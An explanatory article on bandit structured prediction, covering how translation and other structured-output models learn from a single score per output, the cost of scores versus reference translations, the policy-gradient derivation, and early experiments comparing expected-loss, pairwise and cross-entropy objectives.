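# Learning structured outputs from a single score, and what happens when the score is not the true objective

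## The learning problem: one output, one score

Bandit structured prediction is a machine-learning setting in which a system produces one complex output at a time, such as a translation, a parse tree or a program, and receives a single number that rates it. For example, a system translates the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and a user gives the translation three stars out of five. The system gets no information about which word lowered the rating, what a five-star translation would have looked like, or how any other translation would have been rated. The example comes from a real Facebook rating box reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017), except for the rating of three, which is hypothetical.

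### The protocol

In general form, a round has three steps:

1. An input x arrives.
2. The system draws an output y from its policy p(y|x), which is the model seen as a probability distribution over all possible outputs for that input.
3. The system receives an observed score s(x,y) and may use it to adjust its parameters before the next round.

For a translation model, the policy is the probability of the first word given the source sentence, times the probability of the second word given the source and the first word, and so on to the last word. The aim is to maximise the average target score r(x,y) over the inputs that occur and the outputs that the policy draws. The target score is the quality the system ought to maximise, and the observed score is the number it receives. Many papers instead minimise a loss, usually one minus the score, which is equivalent.

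Ordinary supervised training provides full-information feedback. Each input comes with a correct output (in translation, a human translator's version called the reference), which the learner can use to score any candidate, including those it would never have produced itself. Under bandit feedback, the learner gets a score only for the output it produced. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) caution against expecting partial feedback to beat full information and say their method is for situations where full information does not exist.

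*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) defines structured prediction as a task in which a learner makes joint predictions over interdependent variables and observes one joint loss. One of the paper's examples is tagging each word in "John saw Mary" with its part of speech. "Saw" can be a noun or a verb, and the neighbouring words settle which. A larger example is the landing page of a website, where the choice of items and their positions, sizes, fonts and colours all interact, and the visitor reacts to the page as a whole.

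How much one score reveals depends on the number of alternatives. With two possible labels, "wrong" identifies the right answer, but with ten it leaves nine candidates. A 20-word translation from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 to the power of 20 possible forms, or about 10^94, and the system tests only one per round, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The system cannot try them all, but it can still learn because outputs share parameters. An update that makes "thunderstorm" a more likely translation of "Gewitter" in one sentence also makes it more likely in other sentences.

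### BLEU, the usual score

Most of the experiments in this field use BLEU as the score, a metric from 0 to 1 (often printed as 0 to 100) based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. If the candidate is "heavy storm over the capital" and the reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital", the reference contains four of the candidate's five words, two of its four word pairs, one of its three triples and neither of its two four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, with a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference, which does not apply here.

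One of the fractions is zero, so the geometric mean is zero. This rarely happens over a long document, but it happens very often with single sentences, and bandit learning needs a score for each sentence. Researchers therefore smooth the counts. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition run by Amazon and Heidelberg University. The organisers replaced a count of zero with 0.01, which gives the storm sentence a BLEU of about 0.16. Nguyen and colleagues instead add one to the counts, which gives about 0.53 for the same translation and reference. A human reader would probably call the sentence nearly right.

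### Where the name and the setting come from

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine. In the model that gave the field its name, a gambler faces a row of slot machines and pulls one arm per round. The gambler wants to win as much as possible but doesn't know in advance which machine pays best, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout.

A contextual bandit adds information that the gambler can look at before choosing. In the definition used in *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on decision-making by language-model agents, the learner observes a context, chooses an action from a set and receives a reward for that action alone. In online advertising, the standard example, the context is the user and the page, the action is the advertisement, and the reward is a click. The learner doesn't find out whether the user would have clicked on a different advertisement.

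*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) applied this kind of feedback to ordinary classification. The learner picks one of k labels and is told only whether it was right. The paper's algorithm, the Banditron, relies on the fact that a correct guess reveals the true label, so the learner can then update exactly as a supervised learner would. This does not carry over to sentences, because a system will almost never produce the one reference translation, and a three-star rating does not identify it.

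Chang and colleagues extended the contextual bandit to structured outputs and called the result a "structured contextual bandit". They say it differs from a contextual bandit in the size of the action set, which grows exponentially with the length of the output. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy introduced the name "bandit structured prediction" and an algorithm for translation.

The setting also belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards for their actions, and it can be framed there in two ways. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) treats the whole output as one action, so each round is a single decision with an enormous action set. Nguyen and colleagues treat a translation as a sequence of decisions, each choosing one word from the vocabulary, with a reward only after the last word. The data are identical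 under both views, but the word-by-word view raises the question of which word deserved the credit, which some later algorithms try to answer. *SPPO* (2026), a method for training language models on long reasoning problems, returns to the single-decision view, with the prompt as the context and the entire response as one action, on the argument that splitting one final result over many small steps mostly produces noise.

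### Exploration, and why training starts from a working system

A learner has to try outputs other than its current best guess to discover better ones, but if it experiments all the time, it keeps producing bad outputs. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The Banditron handles it by predicting its best label on most rounds and, with a small probability γ, predicting a label at random from the k available.

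Uniform random exploration doesn't work for sentences, because twenty words drawn at random from a dictionary make gibberish, and the system learns almost nothing from a near-zero score for gibberish. Chang and colleagues still use a coin flip to decide when to explore, but they randomize only one action. On an exploring round, their algorithm follows the current policy up to a randomly chosen step, takes one random action, and completes the output with either the learned policy or an existing system, so most of the output stays sensible. The algorithms of Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) don't use a coin flip. They sample from the policy itself, which produces likely outputs often and unlikely ones occasionally, so the same draw serves to explore and exploit. Nguyen and colleagues sample in the same way, as does most current language-model training.

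Sampling from the policy explores only outputs to which the policy already gives some probability. This is the main reason work in this field usually begins from a warm start, a model that has already learned from correct outputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual starting point as "good-but-not-great". Their German–English system trained first on about 186,000 sentences with reference translations and then on about 167,000 with scores only. In the 2017 competition, the starting systems had learned from 5.5 million lines of general text, mostly news, and had to adapt to Amazon product descriptions.

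*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) expresses this point mathematically for language models trained on checkable problems. It classes each response to a prompt as good or bad, with p as the probability of a bad one. In its equation for a common training method, p falls at a rate proportional to (p(1−p))^(3/2) if the checker is perfect. If the model never produces a good response, p equals 1, the rate is zero, and the model doesn't improve. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time initially improves about 27 times more slowly than one that solves it 10% of the time. The equation treats each prompt in isolation, but in a real network, progress on one problem can improve performance on another, so rare or absent success is probably less of a barrier in practice than the equation implies.

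The warm start also complicates measurement. The sum of all scores over the run reflects every bad output a user had to read, but the organisers of the 2017 competition noted that a strong starting system can win on that measure without learning anything. They therefore also measured regret, the average gap between the learner's score and that of a system trained on the hidden product translations. They also inserted the same 4,000 test sentences into the stream twelve times to check whether each system was improving.

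### When the observed score is the target

The algorithms in this early work assume that s(x,y) equals r(x,y), so the number received is the quantity to maximise. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no work on bandit structured prediction that did without this assumption. They called the assumption incredibly useful for building algorithms but highly unrealistic.

The standard experiment builds in the assumption. Researchers take sentences that already have reference translations and hide the references from the learner. For each translation the learner produces, they compute BLEU against the hidden reference and give the learner only that score. They then evaluate the trained system with BLEU too. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy already described this design as standard practice. Researchers use it because it is cheap and repeatable and needs no users.

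The 2017 competition enforced the rules with an online service. A participant's system could submit only one translation per sentence, and it received a score but never saw a reference translation. It had to submit each translation before it could receive the next sentence. The training stream held 1,297,974 sentences.

In such an experiment s and r cannot differ, because the same formula supplies both. BLEU, however, can differ from a reader's opinion. The hidden references in the competition were product descriptions that editors had reworked for Amazon's customers, often quite freely. For "Brenndauer: mindestens 40 Stunden" the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". A system that answered "burn time: at least 40 hours" would have translated correctly but scored badly.

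### How far language-model training fits

Much of the current training of language models on mathematics and programming fits the definition closely. The model receives a problem and writes a full solution, an automatic checker marks the result right or wrong, and that single score applies to the whole response. In mathematics, the checker typically compares the final answer with an answer key that the model does not see, so this is the hidden-reference design used as a real training method. A mark of "right" is more informative than three stars because it shows that no response could have scored higher.

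The usual methods depart from the strict protocol, which allows only one output per input. They sample a group of responses to the same prompt, score each one, and raise or lower the probability of a response according to whether it scored above or below the group's average. The learner still gets no information about the responses it did not sample, but it can compare several outputs for one input. Collecting these scores from users is impractical, because someone who wants to read one translation will not rate 64.

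Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, measured how much the extra attempts help. They trained three small language models, with roughly half a billion to one billion parameters, on one response per problem in each round, using only a right-or-wrong mark as the signal. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the share of unseen problems that the models solved at the first attempt rose by between 0.44 and 0.60. On the harder MATH set, the gains were 0.18, 0.05 and zero. Increasing the number of responses per problem from one to 64 added between 0.04 and 0.17, depending on the model and the problem set. The model that gained nothing on MATH gained the most on GSM8K, where its success rate rose from a value that rounds to 0.00 to 0.60. It had already been through instruction training, so it probably had a fair amount of usable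 skill that its low starting score didn't reflect.

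## Why collect scores instead of correct answers: the cost argument

The usual reason for learning from scores is that they cost less than correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues make this argument about translation. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one. People who aren't translators, and may not even know both languages, can rate translations for even less money. A company that already offers translations can collect ratings from its users for free.

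In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) add the necessary premise that, although a rating gives the learner less information than a reference does, ratings are plentiful enough to make up for this. The argument therefore depends on how many ratings one can buy for the price of a reference, and on how many the learner needs to replace that reference.

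Nguyen and colleagues assert that ratings are cheap, but they did not measure how long rating takes. They simulated their raters, partly to avoid the expense of a full user study. Their point about people who know only one language is also weaker than it looks, because they modelled the simulated raters on crowd workers who saw a reference translation next to the system's translation. Someone who can't read the source needs help of this kind to judge whether the meaning is right, and a reference translation has to be paid for before the rating starts.

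The claim about free feedback has better support. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, obtained 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had left on about 69,000 translated product titles. They also used clicks, which can be collected without asking shoppers for feedback. A shopper who searches in Spanish and clicks on a translated title has probably understood it. But the star ratings did not correlate with those of bilingual annotators, so free scores can be useless.

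### Measured costs

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) made the closest measurement for translation in *Correct Me If You Can*. Ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, each corrected 100 sentences of English TED talks machine-translated into German, and only marked the wrong words in another 100. Correcting took about five times as long, or 42 seconds more per sentence, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. Some of the extra time went on changes that may have been unnecessary, since the students left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking but only 0.3% unedited when correcting.

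The gap between rating a translation and writing a new one may be larger than five to one, because marking errors requires a decision about each word, which rating does not, and correcting a translation is probably quicker than translating from scratch.

Two studies outside translation found similar ratios. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), trained workers chose the better of two machine-written summaries of book passages three times as fast as they wrote summaries themselves. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covered 44 occupations, experts took an average of 404 minutes to produce a piece of work, costing $361 at median wages, and 109 minutes, costing $86, to judge one. Experts reported their own production times, which other experts checked, and software logged the judging times.

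The ratio is probably limited largely by reading, since a judge has to understand the task and the material before giving even a single number. Summarizing whole books is the extreme case, because both the writer and the judge must first read the book. Wu and colleagues avoided this by splitting books into passages, and estimate that collecting data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

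A model can judge work for much less than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the experts themselves. They describe it as faster and cheaper than expert grading. Their cost ratios imply that GPT-5 produced a piece of work for about 76 cents, so a judgement by a similar model probably costs around a dollar or less, compared with $86 for an expert's. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

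### Comparing types of feedback by cost and quality

Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, studied cost and learning together. They adapted a German–English translation system, trained on general text, to TED talks. For each sentence, a second network, the regulator, chose one of three types of feedback: a full correction, markings of the correct words, or the system's own translation, which the system then learned to reproduce with part of its network switched off. After each batch of 32 sentences, the regulator's reward was the improvement in BLEU on held-out sentences, divided by the sum of the feedback's cost and a small constant.

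The feedback was simulated from reference translations. A correction cost one unit per edited character, and a marking cost one unit per word clicked. The table gives the cost of each approach and its BLEU gain on the test talks over a starting score of 24.84.

| Feedback | Cost (edits and clicks) | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full corrections | 417,000 | +0.76 |
| Word markings | 32,000 | +0.26 |
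| The system's own translations | 0 | +0.49 |
| Regulator choosing between corrections and markings | 88,000 | +0.43 |
| Regulator choosing among all three | 18,000 | +0.39 |

Markings took a thirteenth as much human effort as corrections and gave a third of the gain. The regulator with all three options gave half the gain for 4% of the effort. Training on the system's own output, which took no human effort, did better than both on the test talks. Markings did slightly better than this self-training on the validation sentences, so the difference between the two is small. Anyone collecting weak feedback should also check how much the system can improve without it.

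Counting only keystrokes and clicks also overstates the effort that marking saves, because it leaves out reading. In the 2020 user study by Kreutzer and colleagues, correcting took 20 times as many actions per character as marking but only five times as long. If the same fourfold gap applied in this experiment, the thirteenfold reduction in effort would be about threefold. The experiment did not include ratings of whole translations, so it doesn't show how much effort a single score takes.

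Learning only from correct answers isn't always best. When Kreutzer and Riezler transferred their regulators to literary books, a mixture of corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, against 14.87 for corrections alone. They suggest that the published translations were harder to learn from because they were less literal.

### How much a score is worth to the learner

Information theory gives a first estimate of how much information a score and a correct answer can each carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A 20-word reference answer over a vocabulary of 50,000 words carries at most 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits, which is about 134 times as much.

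Both numbers are upper limits. Half of the rated eBay titles had five stars, so a rating carries at most 2 bits. The reference falls much further below its limit, because a trained system can already predict many of its words. If predicting each next word is like choosing among eight equally likely words, the reference carries 3 bits per word, or 60 in total, and some of those bits only record which of several good wordings the translator chose.

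The number of bits in a label is a poor measure of its value for training. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit, but Wu and colleagues found that 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 choices trained a model about as well as 10,000 written summaries. At that point, a choice improved the model about as much as a written summary did, at a third of the price. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. More written summaries had begun to add little, while choices between the model's own outputs still carried information about which of its habits people disliked.

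A learner can also reuse the same reference on every pass through the data. Scores are harder to reuse because the policy produces different outputs as it changes, and under the basic protocol each new output needs its own score.

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) report results from which one can work out how many scores it takes to match one reference translation. They adapted a French–English system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary, once with 40,000 reference translations and once with only scores computed from those references. The starting system, which built its translations from word fragments, had a BLEU of 27.20.

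- With references it reached 33.31, a gain of 6.11, after about 160,000 training sentences, or four passes through the 40,000.
- With scores the best comparable version gained 4.08 after about 755,000 sampled translations, or 19 passes, each translation with its own score.

That is about 19 scores per reference for two-thirds of the gain. This figure is calculated from the paper's tables and assumes that their iteration counts are sentences rather than batches. The paper's limit of 20 passes, or 800,000 sentences, supports this assumption, because 755,000 batches of 20 sentences would far exceed it. A factor of about four comes from the learner using each reference four times. The remaining factor of nearly five reflects that the learner gained less from each training sentence when it learned from scores.

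The conditions favoured the scores, which were exact and much finer-grained than a five-star rating. But the rate depends heavily on the method. In the same experiment, simple preferences between two outputs gave a gain of 1.72 after only about 14,000 comparisons, though they gave almost no gain on TED talks.

At 19 scores per reference, the measured savings of three to five times are far too small. If a reference takes as long as a correction in the 2020 user study, about 50 seconds, a rater would have to read the source and the translation and choose a score in under three seconds for 19 scores to take no longer than one reference.

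A reward model learns from a fixed set of human ratings to predict the scores of new outputs, so the learner can get as many scores as it needs without more human ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) improved a translation system by more than one BLEU point with human ratings of only 800 translations. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model, which probably explains much of why the choices they collected were so useful. But the learner then optimises a predicted human score, and the prediction can be wrong.

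### The price of a reliable score

The costs so far are for one judgement by one person, and people disagree. If raters' errors are independent, averaging over n raters divides the typical error by the square root of n, so halving the error takes four raters and costs four times as much. Averaging does not remove errors that all raters share.

In professional work, grading each sample several times can use up most of the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each sample. At $86 each, three judgements cost $258, or 71% of the $361 it costs to produce the work. The $258 is probably an overestimate, because $86 is the cost of an expert's first look at a task, and a grader who already knows the task should work faster.

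Selecting raters also costs money. In the 2018 study, 16 students rated the 800 translations, 200 of them twice so that the researchers could check each student's consistency. Keeping only the eight more consistent students improved agreement considerably but doubled the price of each rating kept, and the repeats added a quarter to the work. Cheaper feedback can also be less consistent to begin with. In the 2020 study, the students agreed less about which words to mark than about which to correct.

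### When scores are worth buying

References are usually the better purchase if they are available at a normal price and the system is still much worse than the people who write them. Scores make sense when nobody can supply the reference. For example, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler consider a translation system that adapts to one user's purpose and subject. The user can tell whether a translation suits them, but a professional translator may not know what they want. Scores can also replace references once more examples stop helping, which happened after roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples in the summary experiment.

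Scores are also worth collecting when an output is much easier to judge than to produce. How much easier it must be depends on how the learner uses the scores. A threefold difference was enough for Wu and colleagues, who had a reward model and a system that had already learned from thousands of examples. A learner that needs a new human score for every output would need a ratio closer to the 19 to one in the translation experiment. Automatic checkers can easily exceed that ratio, because running a program's tests takes very little effort compared with writing the program.

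If feedback comes free with use and measures the right thing, there is no need to compare its price with that of correct answers. The supply is still limited. The 148,000 ratings from eBay are about a fifth of the number of scores that the 2017 experiment used to gain four BLEU points.

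## How a model learns from one score when the score is the objective

Learning from scores takes many rounds partly because each score is only a noisy indication of how to change the model. Most algorithms in this field use the policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE, which changes an output's log-probability in proportion to its score. A single update often makes the model worse, but the average update points in the direction that increases the expected score fastest. This result assumes, as the early work did, that the score received is the target score r(x,y).

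### From the expected score to an update

For one input x, the expected score of a model with parameters θ is

J(θ) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y),

where the sum runs over every possible output y. To improve the model, the learner needs the gradient ∇J, which lists how fast J changes with each parameter. The parameters affect the probability of an output but not the score of a given output, so

∇J = Σ r(x,y) ∇p(y|x).

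The learner can't compute this sum, because it would need the score of every output. It can't yet estimate the sum from samples either, because the terms are not weighted by the probabilities with which it draws outputs. The log-derivative identity supplies the missing weights. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, so ∇log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

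∇J = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x).

The gradient ∇J is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a learner can estimate it by drawing one output, receiving its score, and computing r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x). This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly ∇J. The learner multiplies it by a small learning rate γ and adds the result to the parameters.

The learner needs only the score's value, not its formula, so BLEU, a star rating or a program's test result can serve as r even though none of them has a derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The policy gradient update resembles supervised training, except that it raises the log-probability of the model's own output, weighted by the score, instead of that of the reference with a weight of one. In a translation model that writes word by word, log p(y|x) is the sum of the words' log-probabilities, so good and bad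 words in the same sentence get the same weight.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose an input has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. The model stores one number for each, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

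For this kind of model, the gradient on each logit is the output's probability times its score minus the expected score, with the subtraction done first. For B, this is 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.46) = 0.072. The full gradient is (−0.036, 0.072, −0.036), so the model should make B more likely and the other two less likely.

Each update uses only one output and its score. If the learner draws A, the gradient of log p(A) with respect to A's logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For the other two logits, the gradient is minus the output's probability, which gives −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying by A's score of 0.4 gives (0.16, −0.12, −0.04). This update wrongly makes A more likely and B less likely. The table lists all three possible updates before multiplication by the learning rate.

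| Output drawn | Probability | Score | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.42 | +0.49 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.46 | −0.036 | +0.072 | −0.036 |

The last row equals the true gradient. Seven rounds in ten push the best output down, but the larger upward pushes in the other three more than compensate. The noise is large even in this tiny problem. A single update is typically 0.38 away from the true gradient, which has a length of only 0.088. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient requires averaging nearly 20 updates.

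Minimising a loss of one minus the score gives the same average update as maximising the score, but the individual updates differ. The losses for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and the learner moves away from each output it draws in proportion to its loss. Drawing A now changes the logits by (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06), which correctly lowers A and raises B. Drawing B changes them by (+0.18, −0.21, +0.03), which lowers the best output because its loss isn't zero. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the average update but can change the noise, and baselines use this to reduce the noise.

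### The log-linear version

The first algorithm for bandit structured prediction (Sokolov et al., 2015) applied this idea to a log-linear model, which describes each output by a list of numbers φ(x,y), called features. In translation, these include the sentence's fluency as scored by a language model, how far the words have moved from their source order, and the sentence's length. A weight vector w determines how much each feature counts, and p(y|x) is proportional to exp(w·φ(x,y)).

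For this model, the gradient of log p(y|x) is φ(x,y) − E[φ(x,y′)], the features of the sampled output minus the average features of outputs under the current policy. With Δ(y) as the loss of the output, one round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Observe an input x and compute the expected features E[φ(x,y′)].
2. Draw an output y from p(y|x) and receive its loss Δ(y).
3. Change the weights to w − γ Δ(y) (φ(x,y) − E[φ(x,y′)]).

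If a poor translation is longer than average, the update lowers the weight on length by an amount that depends on the loss. If the loss is zero, the weights do not change. The three-output example is a special case in which each output has a single feature of its own.

The hardest step is often computing the expected features. With a list of 5,000 candidate translations, a program can sum over the list. For models in which each part of the output interacts only with nearby parts, dynamic programming gives the exact average over exponentially many outputs. Other models need approximate sampling. Neural translation models avoid this step because the network computes the probability of each word directly, and the usual training software can differentiate that probability.

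### What convergence means here

To show that the algorithm converges, Sokolov and colleagues used a theorem that Boris Polyak and Yakov Tsypkin published in 1973. It covers any procedure that changes w to w − γ_t s_t in round t, where s_t is a random vector and γ_t is the learning rate. Here J is the expected loss, which the procedure should reduce. The theorem has four conditions:

- J has a lower bound and a gradient that changes smoothly, by at most a constant L times the change in the weights.
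- The average update direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the true gradient, or ∇J(w_t)·E[s_t] ≥ 0.
- The average squared length of s_t is finite.
- The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with γ_t = 1/t.

Under these conditions, J(w_t) converges with probability one, and the product ∇J(w_t)·E[s_t] goes to zero. For the policy gradient, the average of s_t is ∇J, so this product is the squared length of the gradient, and the gradient must go to zero. The angle condition is much weaker than unbiasedness because the average update only has to point roughly in the right direction, so the result can still hold when the scores contain some error.

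The limit is a critical point, where the gradient is zero. It may not be the best model the learner could reach, because expected loss generally has local optima and flat regions. The three-output example shows how a policy can get close to a critical point too early. If the probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the expected score is 0.40 and the gradient on B's logit drops from 0.072 to 0.003. B is still much better than A, but the learner rarely draws it. The theorem also doesn't bound how many rounds learning takes.

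J averages over all inputs the system might receive, so convergence applies to unseen inputs as well as training inputs, provided each round uses a new input from the same distribution. Experiments usually pass through a fixed set of sentences many times, so researchers still need separate test data to measure how well the result generalises.

### The first translation experiment

In a 2015 experiment, Sokolov and colleagues adapted a French–English translation system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. The system had learned from 1.6 million sentence pairs and produced up to 5,000 candidate translations for each sentence. The learner could only rerank these candidates by adjusting 15 feature weights. It went through 43,194 news sentences 100 times, drawing one translation per sentence on each pass, for a total of about 4.3 million. After each draw, it received the translation's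 loss, which was one minus its BLEU score against a reference translation hidden from the learner.

The paper also tested dueling bandits, a method that Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims published in 2009. The method tries random changes to the weights instead of using the policy gradient. Each round, it shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and compares the best translation under the old weights with the best under the shifted weights. If the translation from the shifted weights is better, the method takes a step in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves the weights alone. This requires feedback on two translations per round.

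Without adaptation, the system had a BLEU of 0.2579 on the news test set. Learning from single scores raised it to 0.2705, and dueling bandits raised it to 0.2731. A system tuned with news references reached 0.2854, so single scores recovered 46% of the possible gain and dueling bandits recovered 55%. The reference-tuned system needed references for only 1,057 sentences because it had only 15 weights to set. Single scores can improve a translation system, but in this case they would have been a very inefficient substitute for references.

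Dueling bandits did well with 15 weights, but random directions become less useful as the number of weights grows, because most of them are nearly at right angles to the direction of improvement. In Sokolov and colleagues' later analysis, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, the known bound on the number of rounds for such a method grows in proportion to the number of weights. The corresponding bound for the policy gradient does not include the number of weights as a factor, although its updates can still be noisier in a larger model. This is a strong reason to prefer the policy gradient for models with hundreds of thousands of weights or more.

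### Three objectives

The 2015 method was slow, so *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) compared it with two alternatives. The three methods share a basic loop but minimise different quantities.

**Expected loss** is the original objective, and its update is the log-linear policy gradient described above.

**Pairwise preference** learning draws two outputs and uses feedback on which is better. The first comes from the current model and the second from the same model with the sign of every weight reversed, so that outputs unlikely under the current model become more likely. If the first output is worse, the model has ranked the pair wrongly, and the update moves the weights away from the first output's features and towards the second's, relative to the average difference between such pairs. If the first output is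 at least as good, the weights stay the same. The feedback can be a plain yes or no, or the difference between the two losses.

In the three-output example, the reversed model draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. The most common pair is A first and C second, which the model already orders correctly. Only one round in six produces an update, and most of those updates come from drawing A first and B second, which is the most important mistake to correct.

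**Cross-entropy** minimisation replaces expected loss with −Σ g(y) log p(y|x), where g is one minus the loss, or simply the score. In a log-linear model this objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Standard theory gives a bound of order 1/ε on the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the minimum. For expected loss and pairwise preference, the bound is of order 1/ε² for bringing the squared length of the gradient down to ε. The bounds use different measures of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest cross-entropy should be faster.

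Cross-entropy can produce very large updates when the learner samples from its own policy. Its sum has no factor of p(y|x), so the learner has to divide each update by the probability of the output it drew. A translation with a score of 0.1 and a probability of one in a million gets a weight of 100,000, while one with a score of 0.7 and a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 2.3. The updates are still correct on average because the learner so rarely draws the first translation, but when it does, that poor translation can overwhelm thousands of useful updates. Sokolov and colleagues limited the weights by dividing by a fixed threshold whenever the probability fell below it. For the translation model that searched the full space of outputs, the threshold was 0.005, so no weight could exceed 200. The cap biases the estimate because unlikely outputs now count for less than they should.

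The objectives also have different optima. If the model can represent any distribution, expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the best output. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the scores. In the example, these probabilities are 0.33 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.08 for C, which give an expected score of 0.55 instead of 0.7. B is still the most likely output, so the cross-entropy optimum is good enough if the deployed system always picks the most likely output, but not if it samples.

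### Which objective learned fastest

The 2016 experiments covered five tasks, and the feedback for each was computed from hidden correct answers. Two were French-to-English translation, again adapting from parliamentary proceedings to news. In the first, the model used 15 weights to rerank 5,000 candidates, and in the second it used around 200,000 active features to search its full space of translations. A third was noun-phrase chunking, which means marking the word groups in a sentence that act as nouns, such as "the old bridge". The other two were recognising handwritten words and sorting news articles into four categories.

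Each bandit entry in the table gives the method's test result and the number of rounds it took to reach its best result on separate development data. Higher BLEU and F1 (a measure of chunking accuracy) are better, as are lower error rates. The two translation systems started with BLEU scores of 0.2588 and 0.2651, and the other three models started with no prior training.

| Task | With correct answers | Expected loss | Pairwise preference | Cross-entropy |
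|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation, candidate lists (BLEU) | 0.2841 | 0.2689 (3.8M) | 0.2745 (1.2M) | 0.2763 (1.2M) |
| Translation, full search (BLEU) | 0.2831 | 0.2667 (370,000) | 0.2733 (115,000) | 0.2713 (281,000) |
| Chunking (F1) | 0.935 | 0.923 (7.5M) | 0.914 (4.7M) | 0.891 (5.9M) |
| Handwriting (error) | 0.099 | 0.261 (14.4M) | 0.332 (9.3M) | 0.257 (37.9M) |
| News categories (error) | 0.040 | 0.031 (2.0M) | 0.083 (0.5M) | 0.035 (1.1M) |

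Pairwise learning was fastest on four tasks and tied on the fifth. In full-search translation, it needed less than a third as many rounds as expected loss and gained 0.8 BLEU points (on the 0 to 100 scale), while expected loss gained less than 0.2. Each round of pairwise learning requires a judgement on two translations, so its 115,000 rounds involved 230,000 translations, still fewer than the 370,000 that expected loss needed.

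But pairwise learning gave the best final result only in full-search translation. It was the worst of the three methods on handwriting and news categories, and on news it had more than twice the error of the others. Counting rounds up to the best development result also favours a method that stops improving early, even at a poor level. The experiments support using pairwise learning to adapt a working translation system quickly, but they don't show that it is the best choice for structured prediction in general.

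A warm start isn't always necessary. In chunking, the model began with all its weights at zero and came close to supervised training using only a single F1 score per sentence. A chunker chooses among just three labels for each word, so random guesses are often partly right and earn different scores. Even so, the expected loss method needed 7.5 million rounds, each with a new score, or about 945 passes through the 7,936 training sentences. In handwriting recognition, which has 26 possible letters at each position, none of the methods came close to the supervised model.

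### Does gradient noise explain the speeds?

Sokolov and colleagues measured how much the updates varied during training, using the same learning rate for every method. In full-search translation, the variance was 35 for cross-entropy, 0.00031 for expected loss and 0.000038 for pairwise preference with yes-or-no feedback. The first figure is over 100,000 times the second, as one would expect because cross-entropy divides by small probabilities. They concluded that these differences in variance could explain why pairwise learning was fast and why cross-entropy was slower than theory suggested.

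This explanation fits the translation results for pairwise learning. Less noisy updates allow larger steps, and the best learning rate for pairwise preference was ten times that for expected loss. The gradient also changed more slowly as the weights moved, with an estimated constant L of 0.08 compared with 1.63 for expected loss.

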